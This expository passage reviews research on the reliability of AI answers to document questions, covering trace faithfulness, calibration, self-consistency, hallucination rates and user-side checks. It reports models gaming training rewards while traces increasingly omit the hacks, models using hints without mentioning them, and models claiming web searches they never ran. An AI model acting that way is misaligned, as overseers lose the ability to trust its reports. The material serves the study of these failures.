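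Some reasoning may never appear as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a news report that OpenAI's Astra model was to use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequential reasoning. The more reasoning a model does this way, the less of its reasoning even a full trace can show.

A full written trace can also leave out what drove the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C, and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. A 2025 Anthropic study found that reasoning models often use such hints without mentioning them.

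*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. The final response didn't mention the hint in more than half of these cases, but both the trace and the response left it out in only 11.8%, so the full trace is much more informative than the response alone.

A hint's influence may also be hard to locate. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint could cause one plainly illogical step or slightly bias many steps. In the second case, a coder who looks for the first departure from the document may find every step defensible. The study restarts the model's reasoning from different points and checks how the spread of final answers changes. Prior knowledge could influence a trace in the same gradual way, which is a good reason to rely on the edit test over the model's stated reasons.

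### A correct trace before a wrong answer

Sometimes a model gives a wrong final answer even though its trace is right. Chen, Liu and colleagues show a mathematics problem on which a small model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reaches the correct result in a long trace full of "wait" and then answers incorrectly. The model's attention was spread widely over the trace as it wrote that answer. They interpret this as a failure to pick out the relevant conclusion from a cluttered trace.

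This is a single case, and the scattered attention could be a result of a messy trace rather than the cause of the error. The researchers also raised accuracy by up to 2.6 percentage points on one benchmark by adjusting the model's internal activity. They made the adjustment during both the reasoning and the answer, so the gain doesn't show how many errors arise at the answer stage.

When a model submits letters that differ from the last conclusion in its trace, the error fits none of the three categories, because the model neither misread the question nor abandoned the right answer while reasoning. This error needs its own label. A coder can spot it by comparing that conclusion with the submitted letters, if the full trace is available.

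### When training changes the trace

Training can make traces less revealing without making the behaviour less common. Google gives an example from a training run where the training signal depended partly on the model's written reasoning. It involves "reward hacks", shortcuts that earn the training reward without doing the task as intended.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the written reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view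 that training on the reasoning caused the drop.

If those features track the real number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of the run, there were about 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned in the traces rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who judged the run by its traces alone would have concluded that hacking had fallen.

The same could happen with errors on document questions. If a developer penalised phrases such as "But wait", coders would probably find less harmful verification in the traces, even if the model still discarded correct answers. Comparing differently trained models using only coded traces is therefore risky. The edit test is less exposed to this problem because it depends on the model's answers, not on how it describes its reasoning.

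## What a user can check before relying on an answer

Someone who asks a model about a contract or a medical paper usually has to decide whether to rely on the answer without an answer key, unlike a researcher sorting errors, who already knows which answers are wrong.

Users still need to check answers, even from better models. GDP.pdf, a test from Surge AI, has tasks based on 100 professional documents with 4,592 pages in total. A response passes only if it meets every criterion that experts wrote for the task. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, 33.2%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models. Many of the failed responses were probably mostly right, but a user would still have had to find what was wrong.

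### Stated confidence

The easiest check is to ask the model how sure it is. The reply is useful if it matches the model's record, so that about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence are correct. Researchers measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence and add up the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

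Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 42 right (70%), then states 60% confidence on the other 40 and gets 22 right (55%). The calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5, or 14 percentage points.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and an early reasoning version of Gemini on five question sets that included no documents. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Their stated confidence matched their accuracy well on the sets where they got nearly everything right, but poorly on harder ones such as GPQA and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions).

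The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −1 for Gemini and nearly −1 for R1 and o3-mini. Claude's was weaker, at −0.69. A model that stated almost the same confidence every time would produce a strong negative correlation. If it always stated 90%, its calibration error would be 5 points where it scored 85% and 50 points where it scored 40%. A user could therefore learn little about whether a question was hard from the confidence that Gemini, R1 or o3-mini stated.

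Longer reasoning had mixed effects on calibration in Mei and colleagues' experiments, although they conclude that models become more overconfident when they reason for longer. They varied the amount of reasoning in only two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. The 2026 conference version of *Reasoning about Uncertainty* reports that more reasoning improved calibration on average. On GPQA, moving from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and the calibration error rose much more. Apparently, reasoning can make a model more confident in a guess when it never learned the relevant fact and can't get it by reasoning.

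The models also became more confident in their wrong answers. Some of this may be a selection effect. If extra reasoning corrects the easiest errors, the remaining ones will tend to be those where the wrong answer looks especially plausible.

*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ordinary models on general knowledge across 57 subjects, once with direct answering and once with step-by-step prompting. It measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter. Step-by-step prompting raised this probability for both right and wrong answers, but more for wrong ones.

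Fu and colleagues then kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. Accuracy on these questions was therefore identical, but reasoning still raised the calibration error of all seven models, from 6 to 21 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7 to 9 points for GPT-4o. The likely reason is that when a model reasons first, the text before its answer letter includes an argument for that answer.

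Reasoning can raise a model's confidence even when the reasoning is wrong. One model was asked which of four signs is *not* a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It wrongly reasoned that a slow heartbeat is a symptom, but still chose slow heartbeat, the correct answer. Its confidence was about 10 points higher than when it answered without reasoning.

These models are now old, and a model's internal probability differs from a number it states to a user. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat a model's high confidence after a long argument as independent evidence for that argument.

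### Asking the model to find flaws

Mei and colleagues also tried a remedy they call introspection. They opened a new session, supplied the reasoning and answer from the first one, and asked the model to estimate its confidence again. In one example, a model dated a commission by Jasper Johns to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. In its review, the model identified rough biographical guesses in its reasoning and lowered its confidence to 20%.

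A neutral request to reconsider slightly worsened calibration on average, while a request to find flaws improved it, especially on SimpleQA. The benefit also varied by model, with calibration improving for o3-mini and R1 but getting worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Better calibration doesn't necessarily help a user choose which answers to trust. If a model is right 60% of the time and always states 90% confidence, its calibration error is 30 percentage points. If asking it to look for flaws in its answers makes it state 60% every time, the error falls to zero, but right and wrong answers still get the same confidence. A useful review would lower confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones.

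Asking a model to find flaws in the reasoning behind an answer is more useful for getting specific objections than for getting a confidence percentage. If the model replies that it never checked the limitations section, the user can read that section. A user of a commercial model may have only a summary of the reasoning to paste in, which limits what the review can find.

### Agreement between runs

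Many people ask a question twice and trust an answer that comes back unchanged. This works well if models rarely repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether this holds for two sizes of Qwen3, each with thinking on and off, and four other models. Each of the eight set-ups answered 1,171 questions eight times, for a total of 74,944 answers. The questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, and none came with a source document.

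Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If n answers are wrong, and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, then:

match rate = sum over wrong answers of nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ n(n − 1)

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it wrong five times, choosing C four times and D once. The match rate is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) ÷ (5 × 4), or 60%.

On GPQA, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a match rate of 65.0% with thinking off and 77.1% with thinking on. If errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the rate would be about 33%. Thinking raised the match rate for both model sizes on all five benchmarks. Each difference is uncertain on its own, but the fact that all ten are increases is good evidence of a real effect.

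Thinking also changes which questions the model gets wrong, and that could have explained the result. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without thinking. One of the ten comparisons then had too few questions, and the match rate rose in the other nine.

The match rate determines how much a repeated answer is worth. If a model is right with probability p on a question, and two wrong answers match with probability c, the chance that two agreeing runs are right is:

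p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)² × c)

| Chance of being right in one run | Errors spread evenly (c = 33%) | Thinking off (c = 65%) | Thinking on (c = 77%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57% | 41% | 37% |
| 60% | 87% | 78% | 75% |
| 80% | 98% | 96% | 95% |

In the top row, where a single run has a 40% chance of being right, agreement raises that chance if errors scatter but lowers it slightly, to 37%, with thinking on. In general, agreement raises the chance of being right only if p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). That threshold is 25% when errors spread evenly and about 44% when wrong answers match 77% of the time.

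Comparing along each row holds p fixed, but thinking usually raises p. The 8-billion-parameter model was right in fewer than half of its runs on 47.0% of GPQA questions without thinking and 33.9% with it. Thinking makes errors less common but makes repeated errors more alike, and Althoubi found that these two effects roughly cancel in the overall benefit of voting.

Agreement between runs can also help separate easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on half of a user's questions and a 40% chance on the other half, and that when two runs are both wrong, they give the same answer 77% of the time. A single run is right 60% of the time. When two runs agree, their answer is right 72% of the time, and when they disagree, the first answer is right only 45% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning to read the document, but agreement is only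 a weak reason to skip reading it.

### More runs and weighted votes

A user who runs the model three or more times can take the most common answer. On a mathematics benchmark, taking the most common of eight answers eliminated about a quarter of the errors from a single run, both for models with trained reasoning and for those without it. The reasoning models already scored about 95% or more, so their accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points. Voting almost never gave a wrong answer to a question that a model usually got right.

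Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to the runs in which the model was more confident. Across eight set-ups and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain one 98.5% of the time. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher probability on the answer was associated with wrong answers when thinking was on, but with right ones when it was off.

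The order of the options can produce false agreement too. Althoubi cites research in which GPT-4.1's majority answers fell from 50% to 29% correct when the options appeared in a different order. The size of that drop is uncertain because the students who ran the experiment didn't record the exact model versions, and results changed far less when Ku shuffled LSAT questions. Shuffling the options between runs takes almost no effort and prevents a bias toward one letter from looking like agreement.

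Repeated runs could be even less informative on document questions, because the same misleading sentence or partly true distractor is present in every run and can mislead the model each time. Althoubi's tests can't show how large this effect is, because they used no documents.

### Guessing instead of declining

A model that admits when it doesn't know something saves the user some checking. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measured this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software. The questions test recall without documents. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, defines the hallucination rate as:

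hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + declined)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining or giving a partly correct one, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. It doesn't measure how many of the model's answers are wrong.

The leading models differ widely in how often they guess. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's models guess much less, with rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. Carbon's launch results came from high reasoning effort, and Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4% for it at medium effort. This suggests that the same model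 may guess more often when it reasons more.

A user who already has an answer needs to know how often the model is right when it answers. If a is the model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, and partly correct answers are left aside, that figure is:

a ÷ (a + (1 − a) × h)

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of questions incorrectly. That implies a hallucination rate, the share of questions not answered correctly that get a wrong answer instead of no answer, of roughly 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. Yet about 87% of the answers it gives are correct, because its accuracy is so high. A hypothetical model with an accuracy of 40% and a hallucination rate of 4% would be correct in 94% of its answers, but it would leave about 58% of the questions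 unanswered.

Neither figure applies directly to document questions. The closest equivalent is a question whose answer isn't in the document, which a model that tends not to decline might answer from prior knowledge. An option to decline, as described earlier, can prevent some of these errors.

### A convincing explanation

People may trust a clear explanation more than any percentage. Fu and colleagues warn that coherent reasoning "can already be highly persuasive to human users", so that a confident wrong answer may escape scrutiny. They did not test this on human readers, but it is a hypothesis worth taking seriously.

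Wrong explanations usually contain many correct statements, as Ku's graded LSAT traces showed, so spot checks can easily miss the mistake. If one of ten statements is wrong, a reader who checks three at random will miss it 70% of the time. A better approach is to find and check the statement that the chosen option depends on.

An explanation can also describe checks that the model never made. Some models in the FlagEval tests claimed to have run web searches when they had not, and a sentence such as "I have verified this against section 4" deserves no more trust than those claims.

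The benefit of a human check depends on how often the reader accepts right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a reader accepts 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. About 86% of the accepted answers are right, which is little better than the 80% from accepting everything. If the reader accepts only 20% of the wrong answers, the figure rises to 95%.

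A study of over-reliance should measure how often readers accept wrong answers and how often they reject correct ones, because a reader who rejects every answer would catch every error. It could give lawyers, doctors or researchers the same answers from a model in three forms: the answer letter alone, the letter with an explanation, and the letter with the relevant passage from the document. If explanations make readers accept more wrong answers and passages make them accept fewer, document tools should show the passage first.

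Users can ask for the relevant passages, choose an option themselves, and only then read the model's explanation. This takes longer, but it gives them their own answer to compare with the model's.

### Four checks

The table shows which errors each of four practical checks can expose. No trial has compared the checks directly, so the entries are based on how each error arises.

| Check | Analytical error | Harmful verification | Prior knowledge | Main cost | What it misses |
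|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the exact passage and read it | Often | Often | Often | A few minutes of reading | Relevant text that the model didn't quote |
| Judge each option separately | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | One run per option | A misreading that recurs every time |
| Remove the document | No | No | Often, as a warning | One short run | Mistakes in reading the document |
| Ask a second model | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | One run, plus time to settle disagreements | Errors that both models make |

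The kettle warranty from the previous section covers the heating element for 12 months plus "a further 24 months", but three models answered 24 months in total.

The best general check is to ask the model for the exact words behind its answer and read them, because this tests the answer itself instead of the model's account of it. Any of the three models might quote the sentence with "a further 24 months". The user can then see that 24 months isn't the total, without knowing whether the model misread the sentence, reached 36 months and then rejected it, or recalled a typical warranty.

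The user should first search the document for the quoted words. Even if the words are there, they may not support the answer, as the QASPER experiment showed.

The main weakness of checking the model's quotations is that the model may have left out relevant text. A merger agreement may state a rule in one clause and list the exceptions in another, and a quotation from the first clause will look complete. It helps to ask the model for definitions, exceptions and anything that counts against the answer, but a model that overlooked an exception once may overlook it again.

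Even people who know a document well can select too little of it. The ELAIPBench question writers chose excerpts meant to be sufficient, but 38% of the questions failed at first when another person tried to answer them from the excerpts alone. Some of those failures were probably due to unclear questions or wrong answer keys, but the figure suggests that a short quotation is often not enough to answer a question about a research paper.

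A user also can't settle a dispute over what a word means by checking quotations. In the *IRCAN* example, the user would have to decide which definition of a hyperparameter was intended.

**Judging options separately.** The user can start a new conversation for each option and ask whether the document supports it. This is most useful for questions with more than one correct answer. If the model accepts an option it left out of its first answer, it may have discarded a correct judgement while working on that answer.

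The user can also use the results to spot questions that need closer reading. Suppose Gemini 3.0 Flash judged one correct option and three subtly false ones independently, at the rates it reached on clinical trial reports. It would accept exactly one option 41% of the time, and that option would be correct in 85% of those cases. In the other 59%, it would accept several options or none, so the user would know that at least one judgement was wrong.

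This check does not catch a consistent misreading. A model that ignores the word "further" will accept 24 months and reject 36 no matter how the user separates the options. The check also works poorly for questions that ask for the *best* answer, because two options may both have support and the model then has to compare them.

A user can ask the same question again without the document. If the question is about a warranty, for example, and the model gives the same answer without seeing it, the model may have relied on what warranties usually say. The answer could still be correct, since this warranty may have the usual terms. Getting the same answer is a stronger warning when the answer is a specific detail of a private document, which the model has no legitimate way to know without seeing it.

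If the model gives a different answer when the document is removed, the document probably affected the original answer, but the model may still have misread it. Editing the decisive passage is a stronger test, but a user who has found that passage can read it instead. Editing makes more sense for an organisation that wants to test models on many documents before choosing one.

A user can also ask a second model, which should get the document and the question but not the first model's answer or reasoning. The experiments with planted mistakes showed that an earlier argument can make a model more likely to reach the same conclusion. If the two models disagree, at least one is wrong, and the user can ask each for the passage that supports its answer.

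The formula for repeated runs also applies to agreement between models, which is more valuable when their wrong answers are less likely to match. Two models with different training may make different mistakes, but they may also share the same expectations about warranties or choose the same distractor. False documents can also mislead both, as they misled all five models that Luo and colleagues tested.

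### Cost and choice of check

The extra runs are cheap for a single question. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Artificial Analysis. If it reads a 15,000-token paper and writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, one run costs about 32 cents, and judging four options separately costs about $1.28. GPT-6.2 Sol would cost a quarter as much. The cost becomes significant for a company that asks thousands of questions about long documents.

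The user's time is usually the main limit on checking. Even the ELAIPBench answer verifiers rarely got a question right within 20 minutes. Reading a quoted passage and the page around it takes much less time than reading the full document, so a user can do it for every answer that matters and read the full document only when the passage is unclear or the checks disagree.

Extra runs are most useful for deciding which passages to read. A researcher screening 200 papers could run each question twice with the options shuffled, read the passages wherever the answers differ, and also read a random sample of passages where the answers agree. The sample is the only part of this procedure that can show how often the model makes the same mistake in both runs.

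All four checks test whether the answer fits the document, so a model that followed the false article about the stab wound could pass the passage check. A doctor treating the patient needs to compare the advice with a reliable outside source. The doctor can also remove the article and ask the question again. If the recommendation changes, the article conflicts with what the model learned in training, even if the conflict never appeared in the model's output.
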